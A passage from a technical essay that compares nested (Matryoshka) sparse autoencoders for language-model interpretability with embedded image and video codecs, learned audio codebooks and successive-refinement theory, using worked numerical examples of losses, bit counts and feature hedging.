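| T = 8, dominant | 15 | 52, −20, 12, 0 | 23 |
| T = 8, subordinate | 18 | 54, −22, 10, 0 | 11 |

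The bit counts assume one yes-or-no bit for each coefficient still below the threshold and one bit for each new sign, with no further compression. A decoder that stops after 10 bits has exactly what an encoder with a 10-bit budget would have sent. If the stream is cut in the middle of a symbol, the leftover bits are useless. The dominant passes account for nearly all of the improvement. The subordinate passes use 6 of the 18 bits and remove only 36 of the 3,372 units of error, but they become more important in a longer stream because most of the large coefficients have already been found.

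### Telling the decoder where the large coefficients are

Half of the bits in the example record which coefficients are large. Said and Pearlman likewise note that this information takes up a large share of the bits. Sparse dictionaries also need bits to identify which latents are active.

Shapiro's coder saves bits by linking coefficients that describe the same place at different scales. Apart from those in the coarsest copy of the image, every coefficient has four "children" at the next finer scale. If a coefficient and all its descendants are below the threshold, the encoder sends a single symbol, a zerotree root, for the whole group. If 9 and 3 in the example are children of −22, one symbol covers all three at T = 32. This works because a patch of sky with no coarse detail seldom has any fine detail. *Image coding using the embedded zerotree wavelet algorithm* (Shapiro, 1993) uses a simple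 model to show that it is easier to predict that a finer coefficient will be small than that it will be large.

Said and Pearlman's 1996 coder, SPIHT (set partitioning in hierarchical trees), sorts coefficients by size without sending the order. The encoder tests whether any coefficient in a group reaches the threshold. If one does, it splits the group by a fixed rule and tests the parts. It sends only the yes-or-no results, and a decoder running the same procedure can reconstruct the order from them. SPIHT gives its best performance at every rate from a single file, whereas earlier coders of this family needed a parameter tuned to each rate to perform at their best. At the time, its results matched or beat those of much more complicated non-embedded methods.

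These coders are good evidence that embedding need not require more bits for the same quality. On satellite images of Kuwait, Shapiro and colleagues compared the zerotree coder with their own earlier wavelet coder, which needed different settings for each rate. At equal rates, the embedded coder's squared error was 15 to 21 per cent lower. The two coders also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of embedding, but any loss from embedding was smaller than the gains from the rest of the design.

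### JPEG 2000 and the choice of where to cut

The JPEG 2000 image standard leaves the decision about ordering until the end of encoding. Its block coder, EBCOT (embedded block coding with optimised truncation), which David Taubman published in 2000, divides the wavelet coefficients into blocks, typically 32 × 32 or 64 × 64, and encodes each block as a separate embedded stream. The encoder then decides how much of each stream to keep.

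Suppose an encoder divides two blocks into pieces of 100 bytes. The first and second pieces of block A remove 5,000 and 1,000 units of squared error, and those of block B remove 3,000 and 2,000. With a limit of 100 bytes, the best choice is the first piece of A. With 200 bytes, it is the first piece of each block, and with 300 bytes the encoder adds the second piece of B. Raising the limit never makes the encoder drop a piece it had already chosen, because each piece of a block removes less error than the one before it. If a block's second piece removed more error than its first, the best choices could stop being nested, so the encoder allows cuts only at points where the error removed per byte keeps falling.

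JPEG 2000 packages these choices as quality layers, each of which may add data to any block. According to Taubman and Marcellin (2002), in *JPEG2000*, cutting a file to size is about as efficient as the traditional method of re-encoding the image with different settings until the file fits. Cutting partway through a layer is somewhat less efficient. An encoder may also assign blocks to layers by a measure of importance other than squared error, for example by putting a tumour in a medical scan ahead of its surroundings.

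The main drawback of fine embedding is the extra computation. In *High Throughput JPEG 2000 (HTJ2K)*, Taubman, Naman and colleagues replaced the block coder with one that runs about ten times as fast or more but gives up quality scalability. The faster coder also compresses slightly less well, so giving up embedding increased speed without saving bits.

Nesting can waste space, as it does in an optional mode of the original JPEG standard based on a Laplacian pyramid. The encoder compresses a small version of the image, enlarges it, and then encodes the difference from the next size up. Taubman and Marcellin point out that the largest difference image has as many samples as the original, the next a quarter as many, and so on. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or about a third more samples than the image. The wavelet transform avoids this because it has only as many coefficients, coarse and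 fine combined, as the image has pixels. A dictionary with many more atoms than the activation has coordinates is closer to the pyramid in this respect.

### Layered video

Video codecs save many bits by predicting each frame from frames the decoder already has and sending only the difference. This makes nesting harder, because a decoder that reads only the base layer has lower-quality copies of those earlier frames than one that reads every layer. If the encoder predicts from the high-quality frames, the base decoder has to predict from different frames than the encoder used, and its errors build up, which is called drift. Predicting only from base-quality frames prevents drift but wastes the detail already sent in the finer layers.

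*Overview of the Scalable Video Coding Extension of the H.264/AVC Standard* (Schwarz, Marpe and Wiegand, 2007) describes older standards that took each of these extremes. The extension to H.264, a widely used video standard, is a compromise. It predicts occasional "key pictures" from base-quality frames, which stops drift from spreading, and predicts the frames between them from the best quality available.

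The usual encoder codes the base layer first, without accounting for the layers above it. The base layer is then as efficient as ordinary single-layer coding, and all the inefficiency is in the finer layer. An improved encoder takes both layers into account when coding the base. On a test clip called "Soccer", this kept the increase in bits over single-layer coding to about 10 per cent at every supported rate, across a range whose highest rate was two to three times the lowest. Schwarz and colleagues present this as what an optimised encoder can achieve, but other clips and settings did worse. Efficiency also fell as they fitted more levels into the same range of rates.

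One suggestion is that an overhead of 10 to 50 per cent might be tolerable, depending on the application. Earlier standards also had scalable modes, but hardly anyone used them, partly because they lost a lot of efficiency and made decoders more complex.

Layers that change only the frame rate are an exception. The encoder arranges frames in a hierarchy, so a decoder can drop the last tier and play the video at half the frame rate. The hierarchy usually improves compression, because the encoder can predict frames in the middle of a group from both earlier and later ones. Nesting has no penalty here because the hierarchy is a good way to encode the video even if no one ever truncates it.

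### Codebooks learned in stages

Neural audio codecs are closer to feature dictionaries because they learn their building blocks from data. Many use residual vector quantisation. An encoder network turns each short stretch of sound into a vector, and the codec finds the nearest entry in a first codebook. It subtracts that entry, finds the nearest match for the remainder in a second codebook, and repeats this for several stages. The decoder adds up the chosen entries and converts the sum back to sound. With eight codebooks of 1,024 entries each, the codec stores 8,192 entries and uses 80 bits per vector, whereas a single codebook at the same bit rate would need 2⁸⁰ entries.

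Codebooks trained only for use together may work badly when the later ones are missing. SoundStream, a codec that Google researchers introduced in 2021, addresses this with quantiser dropout, which uses only the first few stages for each training example and chooses how many at random. This trains every prefix of the stages to give a usable description. The researchers reported that a single model could run at any of several rates between 3 and 18 kilobits per second, with negligible loss of quality compared with models trained for one rate. An important difference from nested feature dictionaries is that SoundStream's encoder can learn to produce vectors that suit the staged codebooks, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to describe the activations that the language model already produces.

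Staged codebooks can also compete with hand-built codecs on images. In *Learning to compress and search visual data in large-scale systems*, Ferdowsi (2019) trained several layers of sparse codes, each encoding what the previous layers had left over, and then adjusted all the layers together. With a limited number of training images, this method gave results comparable to JPEG 2000.

*Learned Layered Coding for Successive Refinement in the Wyner-Ziv Problem* (Joukovsky, De Weerdt and Deligiannis, 2023) compares nested and separate training directly in a smaller experiment. Its networks compress a Gaussian source for a decoder that already has a noisy version of it. In theory, this source can be refined without loss. One nested model sends three binary symbols in turn, and another sends two symbols with four values each. The paper compares them with separate networks trained for each total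 number of possible messages.

When the compressor could not use the decoder's noisy version, and that version was fairly poor, the three-stage model stayed within 0.4 decibels of the separate networks (under 10 per cent more squared error). The two-stage model was 0.7 decibels worse than the separate networks at its first stage and 2.4 decibels worse at its second (about 74 per cent more squared error). When the compressor could use the noisy version, nested and separate models were nearly identical at the same noise level, and the nested models were up to 1.7 decibels better with less noise.

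No nested code can beat the best possible single-stage code at the same rate, so these gains mean that the separate networks were not optimal. Separately trained feature dictionaries are an imperfect baseline for the same reason. They may be some way from the best possible dictionary of their size, so a nested dictionary could match or beat them and still fall short of the best.

### A random dictionary that refines a Gaussian source

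Sparse regression codes use a nested dictionary that provably works. The designer fills a matrix with random Gaussian columns and divides them into sections of M columns each. The encoder picks one column from each section, and the decoder sums them with fixed weights that shrink from one section to the next. Ramji Venkataramanan and colleagues analysed an encoder that takes the sections in order, each time choosing the column that best matches what is left of the data.

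Let the data be a block of n Gaussian samples. If we scale the remainder to length 1, its inner products with the M columns of a new section are M independent standard Gaussian numbers. The largest is about √(2 ln M) when M is large, and subtracting that column with the right weight removes a fraction 2 ln M/n of the squared error. After L sections the fraction left is

$$\left(1-\frac{2\ln M}{n}\right)^{L} \approx e^{-2L\ln M/n} = 2^{-2R}, \qquad R=\frac{L\log_2 M}{n}.$$

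R is the rate in bits per sample, since identifying one column out of M takes log₂ M bits. The result is the Gaussian rate-distortion limit and holds for any number of sections, so a decoder with only the first half of the sections has an ideal description for half the rate.

Codes of practical size are still far from the limit. With 1,000 samples and 100 sections of 1,024 columns, the rate is 1 bit per sample and the ideal error is 0.25. In the formula, the largest of 1,024 Gaussian numbers is 3.72, but its actual average is only about 3.25, so the error is about 0.35.

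Nesting sparse sums of atoms therefore need not be wasteful. The code succeeds because a Gaussian source has the same distribution in every direction, and what remains after each section is another Gaussian source with a smaller variance, so each section repeats the same coding problem on a smaller scale. Activations lack this symmetry, and the random columns would be useless to an interpretability researcher because they don't represent anything.

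### What a learned feature dictionary lacks

Image codecs succeed largely because they use the same basis at every quality. An encoder uses the same wavelets whether it has few bits available or many, so it doesn't have to compromise on the choice of vectors. The basis can be learned, as long as it doesn't depend on the rate. Shapiro and colleagues used principal components to fit a basis to the seven colour bands of each satellite image, and sending it with the image added less than 0.007 bits per pixel. Principal components are nested by construction, since the best two directions for squared error include the best one. Sparse dictionaries lack this property, as the earlier toy example with commas and full stops shows.

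The codecs also choose a new order for every signal. Suppose a second image has the coefficients 3, 9, −22 and 53, the reverse of those in the table. A coder that always kept the first two positions would leave a squared error of 90 on the original image and 3,293 on the reversed one, whereas a coder that kept the two coefficients largest in magnitude would leave 90 on both. A nested dictionary fixes the order of its atoms once, during training. If a token's most important feature is rare and its atom comes late in the dictionary, the coarse level misses it.

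A dictionary can recover part of this freedom by choosing its strongest latents separately for each token, as TopK does. Someone could also shorten a description by keeping only the largest active latents, such as the top 10 of 40. This reduces the number of active latents but not the dictionary's width, so an overseer would still need to understand the whole dictionary.

When atoms overlap, the largest latents are also not always the right ones to keep. For example, suppose a dictionary has atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.70, 0.70, 0.14), and the activation is (1, 1, 0). The best single atom is the third, which leaves a squared error of 0.04 out of 2, but the best pair is the first two, which leave no error. The best one-atom description of this activation is therefore not part of the best two-atom description, even with a fixed dictionary.

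Codecs can also make a coefficient more precise after sending it, by sending more of its digits. Standard sparse autoencoders can't do this, because a latent's value already has full numerical precision at every level, and a finer level adds atoms instead of digits. Researchers could round the latents and send their bits in stages, but this would probably help less than the other two advantages at the short lengths that matter here. In the four-coefficient example, finding the large coefficients removed almost all of the error, and refining them removed about 1 per cent.

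## What a level is in a sparse dictionary, and how nested ones are trained

The levels of a nested dictionary could be defined by any of several sizes: the number of atoms in the dictionary, the number used on each token, or the number of digits in each active latent's value. Some designs also arrange the latents in a tree, which can be made smaller too. Each of these can shrink while the others stay the same, and the results differ. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) from the punctuation example, a token at (2, 5) gives the first latent the value 2 and the second the value 5, or 010 and 101 in binary. In the tree version, the first latent is the parent of the other two.

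| What nests | What the coarse reading keeps | (2, 5) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Width | the first atom | (2, 0) |
| Active count | the strongest latent on this token | (0, 5) |
| Precision | the leading binary digit of each value | (0, 4) |
| Tree depth | latents without a parent | (2, 0) |

Cutting the width or the depth leaves fewer atoms for a person to learn. Keeping only the strongest latents shortens each token's description, but the next token may use different atoms, so the person still needs to learn the whole dictionary. Lower precision makes the values rougher without removing any atoms.

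Width and depth give the same result here, but in a tree a child can fire only when its parent does. On a token at (0, 5), the second latent could fire in an ordinary nested dictionary but not in the tree.

### The Matryoshka loss

The usual way to nest by width is to train on the sum of the reconstruction errors at several widths. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, relate this to two older methods. Nested dropout (Rippel et al., 2014) randomly deletes the later coordinates of a code during training. The early coordinates are kept more often, so the network learns to put the most important information there. Matryoshka representation learning (Kusupati et al., 2022) uses a short list of sizes instead of random deletions. Each prefix of the code feeds a separate linear classifier, and training minimises a weighted sum of the classifiers'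 losses.

A Matryoshka SAE replaces the classifiers with reconstructions of the activation. If d_i is the ith atom and M is the list of widths, the loss that Bussmann and colleagues use is

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m\in M}\Big\|\,x-\Big(b_{dec}+\sum_{i\le m} f_i\,d_i\Big)\Big\|^2$$

plus a standard extra term that discourages dead latents. In pseudocode, with their five widths:

```
f = keep_largest(relu(W_enc x + b_enc))    # once, over all latents
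x_hat = b_dec
loss  = 0
start = 0
for m in [2048, 6144, 14336, 30720, 65536]:
    x_hat = x_hat + sum of f[i] * atom[i] for i from start to m - 1
    loss  = loss + squared_distance(x, x_hat)
    start = m
change the encoder, atoms and biases to reduce loss
```

The encoder takes the most compute, and it runs only once. The first 2,048 latents affect all five errors, while the last 34,816 affect only one, so the early latents have to be useful with or without the later ones.

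The punctuation data show how this can preserve a general latent. Suppose a dictionary has levels of width 1 and 3, and two latents may fire on each punctuation mark. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in that order, the average squared error is 2.25 at the first level and 0 at the second. If the comma atom comes first and the full-stop atom second, the first level reconstructs commas perfectly and full stops not at all. Its error is 25 on one token in eight, which averages to 3.125, and the second level's error is again 0. The two dictionaries have equal error under an ordinary SAE loss, and a sparsity penalty then favours the specific atoms. The Matryoshka loss is lower with the general atom first, at 2.25 compared with 3.125.

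This depends on allowing a second active latent. If only one latent may fire on each punctuation mark, the general atom leaves an error of 2.25 at both levels, for a total of 4.5, while the specific atoms leave a lower total of 3.125. The Matryoshka loss therefore preserves general latents only when they reduce error at the coarse levels by more than they increase it at the fine levels, where they take up one of the active latents.

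### How many latents a coarse level gets

The pseudocode selects the active latents from the whole dictionary before the loop cuts it. A coarse level therefore has only those of its latents that were strong enough to be chosen over latents from every level. Bussmann and colleagues trained a nested SAE with 36,864 latents, of which an average of 32 were active per token. The coarsest level, the first 2,304 latents, contained 22 of them. It therefore had more than two thirds of the active latents in 6 per cent of the dictionary, although nobody had set its active count directly.

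Peter and Søgaard keep the ratio of active latents to width constant when they shorten a dictionary, so one with 256 active latents out of 65,536 gets 64 when they cut it to 16,384. This makes the coarse level easier to control, but the active latents may no longer be nested. A latent could rank among the strongest 64 of the first 16,384 and still miss the top 256 of the full dictionary if enough of the later latents are stronger. A person moving to the finer level would then see that latent disappear, although its atom is still in the dictionary.

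The fixed threshold that BatchTopK uses after training avoids this problem, because adding later latents then has no effect on the earlier ones.

### Choices within Matryoshka training

Nested dictionaries can be trained with fixed widths or with new ones drawn at random for each batch. For their synthetic data, Bussmann and colleagues drew ten prefixes per batch from a distribution that favours short ones, and always included the full dictionary. They used fixed widths for Gemma-2-2B, where these did slightly better. Peter and Søgaard instead found that drawing widths uniformly helped. It also spread importance more smoothly through the dictionary, whereas fixed widths produced plateaus of importance with a drop at each boundary. The order of the latents within a plateau means little, so cutting a fixed-width dictionary between two levels leaves it at a size it wasn't trained for.

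The result also depends on how much weight each level's error gets. An ordinary SAE is the special case in which only the full dictionary's error has any weight. Bussmann and colleagues also tried weighting each level's error in proportion to the number of latents it adds, such as 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 for three levels. This made the result more like an ordinary SAE, with better fidelity for the full dictionary but more absorption. Using fewer levels had a similar effect.

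Another choice is whether errors at the finer levels may change the coarse latents. If training blocks that influence, each group of latents learns to fit what the earlier groups left over, like the stages of a residual quantiser. This removes the pressure from finer levels that causes absorption. But a coarse level trained alone is a very small dictionary, and its atoms tend to mix in features that often occur with their own, a fault called hedging. *A bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, a release of nested SAEs for three Gemma models, explains that in toy models the two faults pull the encoder in opposite directions. Its SAEs therefore let the influence through, so that some pressure towards absorption offsets the hedging. Their first two levels have only 128 and 512 latents, both much narrower than the residual stream, to make it easier to study the features that fire most often.

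Sorting the latents of an ordinary SAE also gives a nested dictionary, without any special training. Reordering them doesn't change the full reconstruction. Peter and Søgaard sort them by average squared value and keep as many from the top as they need. This ranking gave lower error than sorting by how often each latent fires. Average squared values fall roughly in inverse proportion to rank over the middle of the range and faster at the end, so importance is quite concentrated. But sorting can't bring back a general latent that training has removed. In the punctuation case, the two specific atoms tie for first, and keeping either one leaves an error of 3.125, whereas the best single atom would leave 2.25.

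### Matryoshka training in Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* and the technical paper by McDougall and colleagues confirm the team used Matryoshka training. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features*, the loss is a weighted sum over the prefixes.

These SAEs use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets the latent to zero when its value is below that threshold. Training penalises the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target, and also penalises latents that fire very often. Because each latent has its own threshold, the coarse latents keep the same values when someone cuts the dictionary down to a smaller level.

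The announcement advises most users to pick the SAE with 262,000 latents and a medium active count, but doesn't discuss reading the prefixes inside it. McDougall and colleagues used the prefixes as starting points for dictionaries that span several layers of the model. At first they joined a prefix from each layer's SAE, but many of the chosen latents stood for the same concept at different layers. They then went through the layers in order and, for each latent they chose, excluded the most similar latent in every later layer. A coarse level can evidently be a useful summary of one layer and still repeat much of what is in the next layer.

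### Nesting by active count

HierarchicalTopK, a method that Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, introduced, leaves the width alone and nests the active latents on each token. The encoder ranks the latents by value. If x̂_j is the reconstruction from the strongest j, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big\|x-\hat{x}_j\big\|^2 .$$

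The program adds the active atoms one at a time, strongest first, and measures the error after each addition. With K = 128, each training step took about 1 per cent longer than for an equally optimised TopK SAE. Measuring the error only after 1, 8, 16 and so on up to 128 atoms worked as well as measuring it after every atom.

This kind of training helps because an ordinary TopK SAE learns to use its K latents together. Some latents mostly rank near the bottom, so they almost never fire when a user lowers the active count after training. Balagansky and colleagues counted latents that fire less than once in 100,000 tokens. As they reduced the active count from 128 to 32, the number of these rare latents grew much faster in ordinary TopK and BatchTopK SAEs than in theirs.

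They also state that the optimal dictionary under this loss improves with every latent added. The loss encourages that, but it is an average over j and over tokens, so an added latent could still make a particular reconstruction worse.

This kind of nesting gives a dictionary some of the freedom of an image codec, which chooses a new order for every signal.

Matching pursuit is an older way to nest by active count. It picks the atom that best fits the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. The descriptions are nested without a special loss because each step leaves the earlier choices in place. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, mention a sparse autoencoder that Costa and colleagues based on matching pursuit in 2025.

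A longer description can be nested and still be worse than the best one of its length. In the earlier example with overlapping atoms, the atoms were (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.70, 0.70, 0.14), and the activation was (1, 1, 0). Matching pursuit correctly picks the third atom first, which leaves a remainder of about (0.02, 0.02, −0.20) and a squared error of 0.04. The second step can remove only one of the 0.02s, so the error stays at about 0.04, while the best pair, the first two atoms, would have reduced it to zero. Learning the atoms for this procedure can make such cases less common. The procedure is also slow because it picks atoms one at a time, whereas an ordinary SAE computes all its latents at once.

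### Tree-gated dictionaries

In a tree, a fine latent can fire only if its coarse parent does. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses a two-level version called HiSAE. A top-level encoder selects the k strongest parents, and a second encoder selects a few children from each selected parent's own small dictionary. If five parents fire with two children each, the reconstruction is a sum of fifteen atoms. Hill and colleagues trained HiSAE on the internal representations of image classifiers to find concepts such as "apple" and, beneath it, "red apple".

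HiSAE's loss measures only the error of the full sum. The parents decide which children are available, but training does not require the parents alone to give a good reconstruction. Someone who reads only the top level therefore has no particular reason to expect high fidelity.

Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE combines the gates with a Matryoshka-style loss. It divides the latents into layers and assigns each one a parent in an earlier layer, or no parent at all. If g_i is the value that latent i would have without the gate, its actual value is

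$$f_i=\begin{cases} g_i & \text{if its parent is active, or it has none}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The loss sums the squared errors after the first layer, after the first two layers, and so on. This trains the dictionary to reconstruct the activation at each depth, so each depth is a level.

A poor assignment of children to parents wastes latents, since the child of a parent that never fires can't fire either. Training therefore reassigns dead children from time to time. It adds up the reconstruction error on the tokens where each parent fires, then divides the children among the parents so that the smallest error per child is as large as possible. This gives more children to parents that fire often or leave a lot of error. For example, if two parents have total errors of 12 and 5 and there are four children to assign, the first parent gets three and the second gets one.

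The gate is a weak test of whether two latents are related in meaning. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", that always fires when a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" does. The time latent fires only faintly on the political words, but any value above zero satisfies the rule. They also found a latent with no clear meaning that fires on about a fifth of all tokens, which makes it a valid parent under this rule for a great many others.

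They add a second condition to exclude such pairs. They estimate the direction that best separates the child's tokens from all others, and require both atoms to point along it to some extent. The time latent fails this test as a parent of the political latent. They argue for the layered loss on the grounds that it encourages this alignment, since the parent and child must reconstruct the same activation together.

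### Counting latents and counting bits

Either of the usual error measures for dictionaries can serve as the distortion in refinement theory. Rate is harder to define for a dictionary, because the number of active features, which researchers usually report, doesn't account for the dictionary's width or the precision of the feature values.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then a code for each activation. With a lot of data, the one-time cost of the dictionary becomes negligible. The code for one activation takes at most about

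$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 M)\ \text{bits},$$

where L₀ is the active count, M is the width and B is the number of bits for each value. The logarithm is the cost of naming one latent. For an SAE on the small language model GPT-2, with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 coordinates of the activation at the same precision would take 5,376 bits, although the comparison flatters the SAE, which explains only 93 per cent of the variance.

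At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one latent would be active at a time, which is perfect by the usual measure of sparsity, but identifying it would take about 1,999 bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues choose the precision after training by rounding the values more and more coarsely until the error exceeds a set tolerance. On images of handwritten digits, about 5 bits per active latent was enough. Among dictionaries with equal error, one of medium width gave the shortest descriptions. Its atoms looked like pen strokes, while narrower dictionaries had small fragments and wider ones had nearly whole digits.

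Counting bits can also reverse the preference for splitting. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10 per cent of tokens. A dictionary can have one latent for each feature, or three latents, one each for A alone, B alone and both together. The table shows how many bits are needed to send whether each latent is on, when every latent is coded separately.

| | Active latents: two-latent dictionary | Active latents: three-latent dictionary | Bits: two-latent dictionary | Bits: three-latent dictionary |
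|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Half of all A tokens also have B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The three-latent dictionary has a lower active count in both cases, but it takes fewer bits only when the combination is common enough to justify its own latent.

Ayonrinde and colleagues show that a general latent with a specific one beneath it always takes fewer bits than two mutually exclusive latents. Suppose 10 per cent of tokens concern animals and 4 per cent concern birds. A dictionary can use "bird" and "other animal", with 0.10 active latents per token, or it can use "animal" and send "bird" only when "animal" is active, which raises the count to 0.14. The exclusive latents take 0.570 bits per token and the hierarchy takes 0.566. The saving is less than 1 per cent, and it will usually be small when both features are rare. Using description length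 instead of the number of active latents therefore removes the penalty on hierarchies, but it doesn't give a strong reason to prefer them.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy to correct the width instead. It computes each latent's share of the total activation over a dataset, then converts the entropy of those shares into an equivalent number of equally used latents. Two latents with equal shares count as 2, while two with shares of 90 and 10 per cent count as about 1.4. This measures how much of a dictionary is in use, but not the length of a description of one token.

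### Why the general bound does not help here

The rate of a typical dictionary is easy to work out. For Gemma-2-2B, Balagansky and colleagues used 65,536 latents for activations with 2,304 coordinates, and Bussmann and colleagues used the same width with 40 active latents. The number of bits needed to say which 40 are active is

$$\log_2\binom{65{,}536}{40}\approx 481 .$$

The earlier rule of thumb gave about 430 bits. Naming the latents one by one at 16 bits each takes 640 bits, because it also encodes their order, which doesn't affect a sum of atoms. Identifying the latents without their order takes 481 bits, and their values take 280 bits at 7 bits each, so the whole description takes 761 bits, or about a third of a bit per coordinate.

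If each coordinate counts as a sample, Lastras and Berger's half-bit bound on the rate loss allows 2,304 × 0.5 = 1,152 extra bits at each stage, and Feng and Effros's tighter bound allows 876. Both figures exceed the length of the entire description, so neither bound is useful here. The true loss may well be small, but showing that requires an argument or experiment specific to activations.

### Where a Matryoshka SAE departs from the theory

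Even a bound that was tight at low rates would not apply directly to a nested dictionary, because the encoders and decoders in the theory have more freedom than the dictionary's.

| | Refinement theory | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Fine codebook | may depend on the coarse message | the same atoms whatever the coarse latents are |
| Coarse values | the fine decoder may reinterpret them | carried over unchanged and never negative |
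| Combining the stages | any function | addition |
| Unit of encoding | a long block of independent samples | one activation |
| Limit on size | bits | width and active count |

Earlier results on additive codes and single samples already account for some of the error these restrictions cause. Shared values add more error whenever a coarse atom and a fine atom overlap. Suppose the coarse atom is (1, 0), the fine atom is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (4, 3). On its own, the coarse latent should have the value 4, which leaves a squared error of 9. Together, the two atoms can rebuild the activation exactly, but only if the coarse latent has the value 1.75 and the fine one 3.75.

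A Matryoshka SAE has to use one value for both levels. If the two errors have equal weight, the best compromise for this activation is about 3.12. The coarse error rises from 9 to 9.8 and the fine error from 0 to 1.2, so neither level does as well as it could alone. Training can avoid the conflict by turning the fine atom to (0, 1), but that atom is also used for other tokens, for which (0.6, 0.8) may be better.

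An SAE can't give an atom a negative value, which limits corrections further. To reconstruct an activation at (2, 3) exactly, the same pair of atoms would need a coarse value of −0.25. A fine level can therefore cancel part of a coarse reconstruction only if it has an atom that points the other way.

The limit on width has no real counterpart in the theory, where a designer may use a codebook of any size as long as the messages are short enough. Widening a dictionary from 2,048 to 65,536 latents adds only five bits to identify each active latent, or 200 bits for 40 of them, but it makes 32 times as much work for a person who has to learn what the latents mean. A nested dictionary could therefore waste almost no bits and still be a poor choice at a fixed width, or waste many bits and be a good one.

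### When a level matches its rival

Since neither bits nor active latents alone capture the size of a dictionary, a fair test has to fix both the width and the active count. Take a nested dictionary with widths m₁ < m₂ < … < m_n, and choose a layer of the model, a set of activations that played no part in training, and a measure of error. For each level i:

1. Keep the first m_i atoms and remove the rest, without retraining anything. Let k_i be the average number of active latents that remain and D_i the average error.
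2. Train a rival for that size alone, with m_i atoms and an average of k_i active latents. It should have the same kind of encoder, the same training data and number of steps, and the same numerical precision. Let S_i be its average error on the same test activations.

The level matches its rival, within a tolerance ε, if

$$D_i \le S_i+\varepsilon .$$

The nested dictionary keeps full fidelity at every level if this condition holds at all n levels with a single set of weights. A sensible ε is how much the rival's error varies between training runs with different random starting weights. A very good result at one level can't make up for failing the condition at another, since someone using the coarse level gains nothing from the accuracy of the fine one.

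As with the learned codes for Gaussian sources, beating a rival doesn't make a level optimal, because the rival may not be optimal either.

The same definition works for the other kinds of nesting with small changes. In HierarchicalTopK, every level has the same width, so the baseline for j active latents is a full-width TopK SAE trained with K = j. For a tree cut at some depth, the baseline has the same number of latents as the part of the tree above the cut, but no gates.

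A dictionary compared with a nested level has to match the number of latents active in that level after the cut. The coarsest level of Bussmann and colleagues' 36,864-latent SAE had 22 active latents, so a dictionary compared with it should also have 22. Giving it the full dictionary's 32 would let it use about 45% more latents on each token and make the nested level look worse than it is.

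## Why the best small dictionary is rarely the first part of the best large one

A nested dictionary can match separately trained ones at every level only if a very good large dictionary contains a very good small one. Some kinds of data guarantee this, but features that form a hierarchy, such as "dog" and "labrador", usually prevent it. A small dictionary can lower its error by mixing the two features in one atom, but that atom is the wrong starting point for a larger dictionary with room for both.

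### Where nesting costs nothing

Principal components always nest because each new direction only has to capture variation at right angles to the earlier ones. This requires that every component can contribute to every activation and that coefficients can be negative, neither of which an SAE allows.

Sparse features can also nest if they are orthogonal and fire independently. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on data with two such features, present in 25 and 20 per cent of samples. The latent learned the more common feature exactly, so a second latent could learn the other without changing the first atom. Only the bias was wrong, because it included 0.2 of the missing feature, that feature's average value.

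The bias is therefore the one part that doesn't nest. In the small dictionary, it lowers the average squared error from 0.20 to 0.16. If the larger dictionary has to keep the same bias, it has an error of 0.04 on the 80 per cent of samples without the second feature, or 0.032 averaged over all samples. With no bias, it would have no error. Giving each level its own bias would solve this without adding atoms for a person to learn.

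### A parent and a child in one atom

Suppose a model represents "dog" by the direction f₁ and "labrador" by an orthogonal direction f₂, both of length 1. The activation is f₁ on 30 per cent of tokens (dogs other than labradors), f₁ + f₂ on 10 per cent (labradors), and zero on the rest. Latent values can't be negative, and there is no bias.

If a dictionary has only one atom, at an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂, its average squared error is

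$$0.5-\left[0.3\cos^2\theta+0.1(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2\right].$$

The 0.5 is the average squared length of the activations, and the bracket is the part that the atom captures. The error is lowest when tan 2θ = 2/3, so the best atom tilts about 17 degrees towards "labrador". Its error is 0.070, compared with 0.100 for f₁.

A dictionary too narrow to give each feature its own atom mixes some of a missing feature into the atom for another, which is called hedging. Chanin and colleagues attribute hedging to the squared error, which is lower when the atom fits both features imperfectly than when it fits one perfectly and ignores the other. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because the mixed atom fires on exactly the same tokens as an atom for the one feature would.

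Hedging doesn't require a strict hierarchy. Suppose a latent fires at a constant strength whenever f₁ is present, and the dictionary has a bias. The best bias is the average activation when the latent is off, and the best atom is the difference between the averages with the latent on and off:

$$d = f_1+\big[P(f_2\mid f_1)-P(f_2\mid \text{no } f_1)\big]\,f_2 .$$

This simple rule correctly predicts the direction of the tilt in the four toy cases that Chanin and colleagues trained:

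| Relation between the features | P(f₂ given f₁) | P(f₂ without f₁) | Share of f₂ by the rule | Trained atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | f₁ alone |
| f₂ only with f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | mixes in f₂, at about a quarter of the strength of f₁ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | mixes in f₂, unless the sparsity penalty is high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | mixes in a negative amount of f₂ |

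An SAE with two latents recovered both features exactly in the two correlated cases. The strict hierarchy is harder because even a large enough dictionary may not represent the parent and child as separate latents.

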